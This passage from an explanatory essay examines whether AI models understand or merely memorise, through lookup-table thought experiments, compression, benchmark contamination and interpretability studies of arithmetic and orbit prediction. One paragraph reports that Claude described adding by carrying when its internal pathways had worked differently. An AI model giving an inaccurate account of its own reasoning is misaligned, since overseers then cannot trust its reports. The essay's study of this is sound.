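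There is direct evidence that models use the pictures. When Gu and colleagues removed the clues in the options by replacing all the wrong answers with unrelated ones, GPT-5's score with pictures rose from 66% to 91%. This is partly because unrelated answers are easy to rule out, but a model can only do that if it gets something from the picture. In another test, they swapped the pictures in 40 questions so that a previously wrong answer became right. GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52%, which they take as a sign of brittleness, but it could have scored at most 17% if it had ignored the pictures and repeated its old answers. Clever Hans, by contrast, got almost everything wrong when he couldn't see his questioner.

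How much images help also varies widely by domain. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested five commercial models on questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video. Including the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain. A model's performance on document questions is therefore a poor guide to whether it uses the image when answering questions about X-rays.

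GPT-4o answered 52% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, without the images. MMMU doesn't seem to have the kind of regularities that VSI-Bench has, since Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from training on its text. Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's score mostly to what it had learned before being tested. They also found that larger language models do better on MMMU without images, while size makes no difference on VSI-Bench. Some of what GPT-4o had learned may be knowledge of the subjects, and some may be memory of the test's answers.

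MMMU-Pro tried to fix this by dropping the questions that text-only models could answer. GPT-5.1 later answered 48% of MMMU-Pro without images, possibly because it had more knowledge than the models used for filtering. If so, benchmarks filtered this way will need filtering again as models improve.

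## Lookup tables, compression and memorised test answers

GPT-4o may have answered some benchmark questions without the images because it had memorised the answers. Predictor C relies entirely on memorised answers, and its table covers only the pendulums in one workshop. Philosophers have asked what we should think of a table so large that nobody could name a case missing from it.

### Block's conversation machine

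In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Some people turned the test into a definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might type. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued against this definition by describing a machine that meets it:

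1. A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so there are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour.
2. A clever team with unlimited time goes through them all and keeps those in which one party always responds sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team imagines what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.
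3. The machine stores the conversations that the team kept. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds those that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

This machine would pass any test of up to an hour, whatever the judge typed. Yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

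Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by changing the conditions of the test, but changing the questions wouldn't expose Block's machine within the hour, because the team has already prepared for all of them. The machine couldn't discuss news from after the team finished, but Block points out that an intelligent castaway couldn't either. Not everyone accepts his conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* maintains that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that a fair version of the example can't have thinking beings produce the table by acting out the replies. Removing the team makes it harder to attribute the machine's pun to someone else.

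### Adding twenty numbers

One objection is that the machine would be too big. Block considers a rough estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's test takes about 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, strings to consider. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition he is attacking is a claim about the concept of intelligence.

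Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, thinks that size matters more than this. He argues mainly against John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book so well that people outside take his replies for a native speaker's. Searle says the man wouldn't understand Chinese even if he memorised the book. Levesque answers that this depends on what is in the book, and he uses arithmetic as a case where we can check this.

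In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then to the section for the second, and finds the sum after looking up the twentieth. Levesque agrees that this isn't adding. But Book A needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, and he puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so every atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A partial book with 10²⁰ entries, about the most that anyone could store when he wrote, would cover only one list in 10¹⁸⁰.

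Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits, with instructions for carrying and for working through the columns from right to left. According to Levesque, a person who memorised it would know how to add such lists, even if they had never heard of addition.

These books differ in more than the number of stored entries. Book C comes with a device that holds the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, 10²⁰ entries in all, and explains how to use it on longer lists. Levesque counts this as adding, in base ten billion instead of base ten. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, though, the person could look up each answer in one step, and Levesque says that memorising the device's contents wouldn't amount to knowing how to add. Both cases use the same table, but the instructions for long lists would work for lists of any length, while a single lookup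 can add only two numbers.

Levesque concludes that anyone who produces these sums without an impossibly large table must break the numbers into parts, work on the parts and combine the results, and that any such procedure is addition. He argues that if nobody can fake a sum of twenty numbers, nobody can fake an unrestricted conversation in Chinese, which is far more complicated.

His argument about addition is convincing, but it is weaker when extended to Chinese. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, whereas a judge may accept many replies to a remark, including vague ones. Block describes a short program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. It fooled people in short conversations, but rarely for long if they were exploring what it could do.

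### How long could a table keep talking?

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates how long a conversation a lookup table could sustain. He assumes that the universe can store one bit in every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, below which physicists expect any attempt at storage to collapse into a black hole. That gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. English carries about one bit per character, so each added character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. That number passes 10²⁰⁰ after about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech. Even with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much storage, the limit would be only about four minutes.

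In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber adds that the machine has to fetch its replies, and no signal travels faster than light. The longest test that a table can cover is

t = log₂(αr³)/β,

where r is the radius of the store in light-seconds, α is the number of bits that a store with a radius of one light-second could hold (about 5 × 10¹³¹), and β is the rate of speech, 16.7 bits per second. A store the size of the universe gives 37 seconds, but most of its contents would arrive billions of years late. If the signal has to arrive before the test ends, the limit is 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius that held a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

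A smaller table might still pass if the judge happened to ask only questions it covered. Shieber therefore has the judge choose many tests at random. If a machine can respond sensibly in at most half of all possible tests, its chance of passing three quarters of k random ones is less than e^(−k/16). For 100 tests, that is below 1 in 500.

Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), uses a lookup table to rebut the claim that no computer could pass the Turing test. Even if a conversation could run to 10²⁰ bits, the table of replies would be finite, so a program that passes exists in principle. Skeptics would have to claim instead that every such program needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test, and nobody has proved that.

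Aaronson also discusses a common reply to Searle. According to this reply, a giant lookup table wouldn't understand anything, but a compact program with the same behaviour would, because it could only be so compact if it had concepts and could learn and reason. He finds this interesting but won't endorse it, because whether a program has a mind would then depend on how fast its size grows.

Shieber says only that he has defeated Block's argument and that another might succeed, and his caution seems right. The size argument shows that a system isn't Block's machine if it can talk for several minutes with a judge who asks whatever they like. It doesn't show how the system does work, and a system could lack understanding without being a table. Block suggests a hybrid of a fairly small table and a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's. He also imagines a computer that calculates the movement of every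 particle in your body and so replies exactly as you would. Its program wouldn't need to grow as the conversation went on, yet Block thinks it wouldn't be intelligent. Many people would disagree, and he later told Shieber that a similar claim, about simulating a person's psychology, went too far.

The size argument also holds only if the number of possible cases is enormous. A table can easily cover the limited number of pendulums in a workshop or questions in a benchmark.

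### Description length

The difference between Book A and Book B can be stated in bits. Suppose D is a set of data and H is a hypothesis about it. The minimum description length principle recommends the hypothesis that makes

L(H) + L(D|H)

as small as possible, where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state whatever it leaves unexplained. A hypothesis compresses the data if this total is smaller than L(D), the length of a plain list.

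There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the sum of each pair is one of the 199 numbers from 0 to 198. Picking out one of 199 possibilities takes log₂ 199, or about 7.6, bits, so a list of all the sums takes about 76,000 bits. Giving shorter codes to common sums such as 99 would save less than 4%.

A Python program that goes through the pairs in order and prints every sum takes 52 characters, or 416 bits at eight bits per character. The program reproduces the data exactly, so L(D|H) is zero and the total is 416 bits.

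Someone who understands only part of the pattern can still compress the list somewhat. Someone who noticed only that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter could leave out nearly half the list, reducing it to about 39,000 bits. A program that adds but never carries gets 4,500 of the sums wrong. Marking which answers are wrong takes about 9,900 bits and correcting them takes another 34,400, so the total, including the program, is about 45,000. Someone who then noticed that the wrong answers are all exactly ten too low, and occur whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, could drop the corrections and go back to a short program.

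The difference between table and program widens as the range grows:

| Numbers added | Pairs | Table | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 10 thousand | 76 thousand bits | 416 bits |
| 0 to 999 | 1 million | 11 million bits | 432 bits |
| 0 to 9,999 | 100 million | 1.4 billion bits | 448 bits |

The program gets longer only because it has to state where to stop, and its method of adding stays the same. Freeborn defines memorisation as the limit at which a model achieves no compression and its length grows with the amount of data rather than with the complexity of the underlying regularities.

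### Is compression understanding?

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin has long argued that understanding something means compressing it, and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defended an account of understanding as compression in 2019. The idea fits addition well. Freeborn agrees that understanding requires compression but thinks it is not enough, because shortcuts compress data too.

The ink classifier shows how well a shortcut can do this. Suppose someone wants to record the diagnoses of 1,000 skin lesions, half of them cancerous. A plain list takes 1,000 bits. With a cue that is right with probability p, the list needs only enough bits to correct the cue's mistakes, which is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per lesion. As before, the look of the lesion is right 85% of the time everywhere, and the ink 95% of the time in the training clinics. If the same codes are then used in clinics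 where the ink is uninformative, the lengths are:

| Cue | Clinics like those in training | Clinics where ink is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Look of the lesion | 610 bits | 610 bits |
| Ink | 286 bits | 2,198 bits |

In the training clinics, the ink compresses the diagnoses more than twice as well as the lesion's appearance does. The rule for reading ink is probably shorter too, so counting L(H) would increase the ink's advantage. In the other clinics, a code that relies on the ink makes the encoded list of diagnoses more than twice as long as using no cue, because the code is designed for rare mistakes and uses 4.3 bits for each one.

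Freeborn says that a shortcut compresses noise instead of signal, but "noise" seems the wrong word for the ink. It suggests a pattern that arose by chance in one sample, and new photographs from the same clinics would show the same correlation. The correlation is a real regularity that holds over a narrow range. Understanding requires compressing a regularity that holds beyond the sample, over the range where someone means to use the model. We can't tell from the length of the description whether a regularity holds that widely.

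Compressed data may also give no answers beyond the original data. Ordinary file-compression software would shorten the list of 10,000 sums by finding repeated strings, but unpacking the file would only return the same sums, which don't include 100 + 7.

### Are language models lookup tables?

Some critics describe language models as little more than stochastic lookup tables, which return stored text with an element of chance. A model can't store a reply to every prompt, for the same reason that Book A can't exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts twenty pieces long. But this size argument doesn't rule out that a model stores fragments and recombines them.

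Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that lookup doesn't explain everything these models do, and that they rely partly on representations. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in conditions, and the state helps cause that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink at the factory that printed it, but a walker uses it only to get around, so for the walker the map represents only the streets.

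A stored answer to one exact question does badly on the third condition, because a small change to the question can leave the system with no matching answer. Yetman doesn't claim that models never memorise, and leaves open whether their representations amount to understanding.

Neural networks can memorise. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which networks learned random labels perfectly. Random labels follow no rule, so the networks could only have stored them. Yet the same kind of network did well on new examples when the labels were real. Language models can also reproduce some of their training text word for word, though Freeborn considers this very rare compared with everything else they do. A network's ability to memorise therefore doesn't show that it has memorised in a particular case. Some networks store answers first and only later move to a rule.

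In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings of bits, which leave nothing to learn except the strings themselves. They estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 10 billion parameters could hold 36 billion bits, or about 7 billion words by Shieber's estimate of one bit per character. Developers train models of that size on trillions of words, so one can store only a small fraction of its training text.

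Test answers would fit easily, however. The answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options take 2,000 bits. Another 30 bits per question would be enough to recognise each question, bringing the total to 32,000 bits. About 9,000 parameters could hold that much, which is less than a millionth of the model.

### Benchmark answers in the training data

Researchers call a benchmark contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are posted.

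The most direct check for memorised answers is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school-level maths word problems, and called the new set GSM1k. Some models scored up to about 8% lower on it. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. The scores of the leading models of the time fell very little.

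A small loss doesn't show that a model has memorised little. Suppose a model would solve a fraction p of the questions by its own ability, and has memorised the answers to a random fraction c. Its score is then

p + c(1 − p).

Suppose a model has memorised half the answers on a test. If it could solve 50% of the questions without memorising, it scores 75%, which is 25 points too high. If it could solve 95%, it scores 97.5%, and a new set of questions lowers its score by only 2.5 points. So the GSM1k results are good evidence that the leading models could solve new problems of this kind, but weak evidence about how many old ones they had memorised.

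Contamination became a more serious problem for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks that developers widely used to measure progress in programming. Each task gives the model a real problem report from one of 12 public Python projects, and the model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) gave models only the text of the reports and asked which file needed fixing. The best result was 76% on the benchmark, against 53% for projects outside it. Part of the difference could come from familiarity with well-known projects rather than memory of particular fixes.

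OpenAI found clearer evidence of memorisation and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID number. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

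The benchmark also had faulty tests, which made memorisation more useful. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that one of its older models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required details that the description didn't mention, so a correct solution could fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it.

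A programmer who knew the software's history might have recalled the same thing, but that knowledge wouldn't help with a new fault that nobody has fixed yet. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added about six points to GPT-5.2's score, and it may have helped with some of the fair tasks too. That is a large effect, since the best score on the benchmark had risen by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

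OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. The best score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed some broken tasks, because only about 70% of the tasks were sound. It may have done so without remembering the answers, because some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

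## Tables, heuristics and general rules inside neural networks

OpenAI could tell that models had memorised some SWE-bench fixes because the models reproduced them. More often, researchers cannot tell from the output whether a model has memorised an answer or worked it out, so some study the calculations inside the network. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. Several of its clear findings concern arithmetic, where it is easy to say what a table, a rule of thumb and a general method would look like.

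### Memorising first, generalising later

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. The total starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. With a modulus of 12, for example, 9 + 5 = 2.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on part of the table for an operation like this and tested them on the rest. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. In one run, they trained a network on half the table for division with a modulus of 97. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps. It did little better than chance on the other half for about 100,000 steps, but after nearly a million it got almost all of that half right too. Power and colleagues named this late improvement "grokking".

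The network had about 400,000 parameters. If each could store 3.6 bits, as John Morris and colleagues estimated for language models, the network had room for more than twenty copies of the whole table, so it didn't need to find a rule to save space.

The delay depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. On one task, when the network was trained on 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% lengthened the delay by 40 to 50%. With much more of the table, the two scores rose more or less together. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network only memorised its training examples and never generalised within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

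### Adding angles on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes once it generalises. Theirs was a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums with a modulus of 113. It adds a and b like this:

1. It turns each number into an angle, wa or wb, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
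2. It adds the angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores and picks the highest.

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the total resets at 113 without any extra step. For 70 + 60, the angle for 130 is the same as the angle for 17, the right answer.

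The network needs several circles because one doesn't separate the answers well. On any single circle, some wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. But the wrong answers that score this high differ from circle to circle. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores only 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the calculation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's error much larger, and deleting all five reduced the network to guessing. Deleting everything except the five frequencies lowered the error by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network relies on the circles, because a description that just happened to match its outputs would not predict which deletions increase the error.

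The same kind of deletion also showed what happened during the long wait. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network stored answers and did not use the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually began using the circles on its training examples, but its performance on new sums hardly changed. Then, up to about pass 14,000, it lost the stored answers, and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the stored answers as noise that had been hampering the general method. Anyone who tested the network on new sums at pass 9,000 would therefore have concluded that it had only memorised, even though it already contained much of a general method.

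The stored answers seem to disappear mainly because of weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the parameters. Once both methods fit the training data, weight decay favours the circles because they need smaller parameters. Nanda's networks never grokked without weight decay or some other restraint of this kind. Power's most dramatic run used no weight decay, but it trained on small random batches, whose noise may have had a similar effect.

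*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) conjectures that memorising and generalising circuits are the only two kinds that matter for the error on this task. But networks can learn more than one general method. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that changing the training settings produced different circuits for the same sums.

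A general method can also look disorderly if researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks that had grokked modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much less orderly method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that these networks turn multiplication into addition. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 can be written as 3² and 6 as 3³, because 9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6 when divided by 7. To multiply 2 by 6, you can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as 12 does. When the researchers analysed the networks in terms of exponents instead of the numbers themselves, only a few frequencies remained.

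### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers have found less tidy methods in language models, which learn arithmetic alongside everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue that the models they studied use a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons each follow a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron, for example, favours results between 4 and 6 and results with a particular digit pattern, so it raises the chances of answers such as 5 and 905. These heuristics apply only to limited ranges of numbers.

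Queloz and Beckmann discuss a case from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway makes a rough estimate of the total, about 92, by drawing on sums that the model has memorised. Another uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Neither pathway can add on its own, but combining them can give the exact total. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the combination is right whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85, the nearest number ending in 5. Finding the final digit takes a table of only 100 entries, the same table as in Levesque's pamphlet, and the estimate replaces the pamphlet's instructions for carrying.

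The evidence for the two pathways is an attribution graph, an approximate map of which features activated which others as the model produced one answer. A feature is an internal signal that stands for something, such as "Texas" or "ends in 5". Such a graph is more convincing when researchers also change a feature and observe the effect. Lindsey and colleagues did this in a medical case, where the same model had to choose the next symptom to ask a pregnant patient about. It chose visual disturbances, and the graph linked this choice to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead asked about loss of appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis.

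### A shared adding circuit in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, did many more interventions on another older model, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it ordinary sums and questions such as "what month is six months after August?", with similar ones about weekdays and hours. To answer the August question, the model adds 6 to 8, the number for August, to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though earlier work had shown that it represents the months as points on a circle, which would have let it answer by moving six places round.

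To show this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from one question into another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. This worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model gave the predicted number in over 60% of these tests, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never gave a month.

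They then looked for the neurons that do the adding and found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in one part of one layer. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%. Most of the new errors involved large numbers, so the 28 probably don't include all the neurons that handle size.

These neurons also use circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 5, the number 14 is in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but the circle with period 20 separates all four. Two of the neurons distinguish odd totals from even ones. When Feucht's group switched off only these two, the model became more likely to give an answer that was off by one.

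The circuit often adds correctly even when the model's answer is wrong. On questions about up to twelve months, most errors came when the answer ran past December into the next year. When the model got a months question wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, copying its internal state into an ordinary addition problem produced the correct total (here, 20 + 10 = 30) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model failed to convert the total into a month, such as 30 into June. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model makes that conversion, and they don't assume that other models add in the same way.

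The results also show that finding a useful structure inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it for the task. The model has a circle of months but doesn't use it to add. At the point where the model produces its answer, the circle appears only several layers after the addition.

These findings may conflict less with the "bag of heuristics" than they seem. One of the 28 neurons responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five, as in six hours after 15:00. Together with the other neurons of period 5, it helps compute a remainder that is correct for any sum, but someone who studied it alone would call it a crude heuristic.

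### Why networks mix methods

Training rewards a network for reducing its errors, whether it uses one method or several. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a shared running total, which Queloz and Beckmann compare to notes on a jury's table. A stored answer, a rough estimate and a general method can all contribute to the same final output, and an earlier contribution stays unless a later component cancels it. The network Nanda studied dropped its stored answers only because training penalised large parameters and the general method covered every case.

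A language model is unlikely to have one general method for every case. It has to memorize names, idioms and historical dates, but it can calculate sums. It also has a limited number of layers to produce each piece of text, so a quick heuristic can be more useful than a procedure too long to finish within those layers.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Networks with arithmetic circuits have learned a general method, or a good part of one. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that apparently didn't, although its predictions were almost perfect. Similarly, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits before Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that also governs other kinds of motion.

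Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999, far better than baselines that predicted no movement or the average position. They then trained it further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as

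F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had been using something like this law to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples to learn the new task.

The researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the network couldn't have inferred that mass from the planet's path. To make the test fair, the researchers gave it two known forces from each test system. They then used software to search for a formula relating the network's predictions to the masses and the distance, and repeated the search on five sets of solar systems. The search found five different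 formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance. When the researchers gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

Search software of this kind returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly noise, so the five formulas do not necessarily mean that the network contained five laws. But the poor predictions are good evidence that the network had not organised its knowledge around forces. Vafa's group also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, in case the problem was that planets are much lighter than their suns, and the formula was again nonsense.

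The simulated planets did not pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. This was a simple region for a rule that continued the ellipse. Such a rule would have made no mistakes, so training put little pressure on the network to learn about forces.

### A reply from Stanford

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way Vafa's group set up the network. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn from the data which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned this. In its internal map, a circular orbit became four blurry clusters. Without a reliable measure of a planet's distance from its sun, the network can't calculate a force that depends on that distance.

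Liu and colleagues trained new networks on coordinates given as ordinary numbers and varied how many earlier positions the network could use. They examined what the networks had learned with linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal signals matches some quantity. With 100 earlier positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The researchers call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian networks were better at predicting orbits far ahead, so anyone choosing by prediction score would have picked them.

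This shows that the design of a network can determine which regularity it learns, but it's weaker evidence than it looks that a network can discover Newton's law. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only the last two positions has to calculate the last term to predict the next one accurately, so a quantity proportional to the force almost has to be present. Two positions were enough only because every sun in this experiment had the same mass. In Vafa's simulations the suns' masses varied tenfold, and two positions don't reveal how heavy the sun is. Liu and colleagues also looked for the force with probes, a less demanding test than learning to predict forces from a few examples.

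Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose conditions that help in judging such results. Simple probes must recover the relevant part of the world from the network's internal state, and equally simple probes must fail to recover it from the raw input. Otherwise the result could be due to the data rather than the network. The planets' positions in Liu's networks fail the second condition, because the networks received them directly. The force meets it, because it isn't a weighted sum of the positions.

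### Understanding in pieces

Freeborn thinks we should expect mixed results like these. People ask how networks could do so well without any understanding, and also how they could fail at such easy things if they had any. According to his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, networks often grasp real structure, but in separate pieces that are reliable only locally. The quantities inside the network often don't match the natural variables of the subject, and few general principles connect the pieces.

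Many neural networks use units that output the larger of zero and their input. A plain network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula in each, so it approximates a smooth surface with many flat patches. Freeborn accepts that such networks are literally curve fitters. But this structure alone can't make understanding fractured, because Nanda's network used the same kind of unit and learned one method for all 12,769 sums.

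The hypothesis fits some of the evidence better than the rest. Nanda's network has an odd way of representing numbers but is otherwise unified. Llama's adding circuit serves four kinds of question, and the break comes afterwards, when the model has to turn a total back into a month. The best example of a fragment may come from Vafa's tests with the board game Othello. Vafa's team took a network that could already play legal moves and trained it to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one, so the network had learned as much about the board as its original task required.

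### Can heuristics be part of understanding?

Sceptics often treat the discovery of a heuristic as proof that a model doesn't understand. Queloz and Beckmann call this the heuristic exclusion fallacy. The argument runs:

1. The model's success at a task depends partly on a cheap heuristic.
2. That heuristic alone would not be a sound way to do the task.
3. So the model's success doesn't come from a sound mechanism.
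4. So it doesn't show understanding.

Step 3 doesn't follow, because a method can work even if one of its parts would give wrong answers on its own. Claude's estimate of 92 is the wrong answer to 36 + 59, but it is close enough to pick out 95 from the numbers ending in 5.

They propose their own condition for understanding to replace the sceptics' argument. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if the case correctly activates sound circuitry and that circuitry controls the output. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its internal states mirror the parts of the subject that matter to the task, and that it would reliably give correct answers if nothing interfered. To understand a whole domain, a model must meet this condition reliably across a stated range of cases, though it may use different circuits for different cases.

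Applied to the arithmetic cases, the condition gives different results:

| Case | Is there sound circuitry? | Does it come into play? | Does it control the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's network at the end of training | yes, for all sums with a modulus of 113 | yes | yes; without the five frequencies it guesses |
| The same network at pass 9,000 | largely | yes | not on new sums, where stored answers interfere |
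| Claude, 36 + 59 | yes, if the estimate is always within 5 | yes, in this case | apparently |
| Llama, ordinary sums | largely | yes | mostly; accuracy falls from 95% to 24% without it |
| Llama, months past December | yes for the total, doubtful for the conversion | often | often not |

Claude therefore passes for the single sum that Lindsey and colleagues traced. Whether it understands two-digit addition in general depends on how often the estimate is close enough and whether the two pathways are active for other sums, which one graph can't show. It also depends on what we expect understanding to include. When asked how it got 95, Claude described adding the ones, carrying and adding the tens, which isn't what it had done. In a person, this mismatch would count against understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a model may use separate circuits to do a sum and to explain it, so we should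 attribute each ability separately.

They are right about the fallacy, but they don't say much about when a collection of heuristics amounts to a sound mechanism. It helps to ask whether the heuristics constrain the same answer or cover different cases. The estimate and the final digit both narrow down the same answer, 95, and Llama's circles also work together on each answer, which is why a few such heuristics can handle thousands of sums. If each heuristic covered only a small range of sums, the model would need more of them as the range grew, much as a table needs more entries. Nikankin's heuristics apply to limited ranges, but they could also constrain the same answer where those ranges overlap, so they may fall in between.

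Some heuristics clearly replace understanding. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of the language model GPT-2 that reliably sorted film reviews into positive and negative by relying on correlations between actors' names and the verdicts. Replacing a name with one that had the opposite association often reversed the answer, so in those cases the name rather than the rest of the review decided it.

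### Absent or outvoted?

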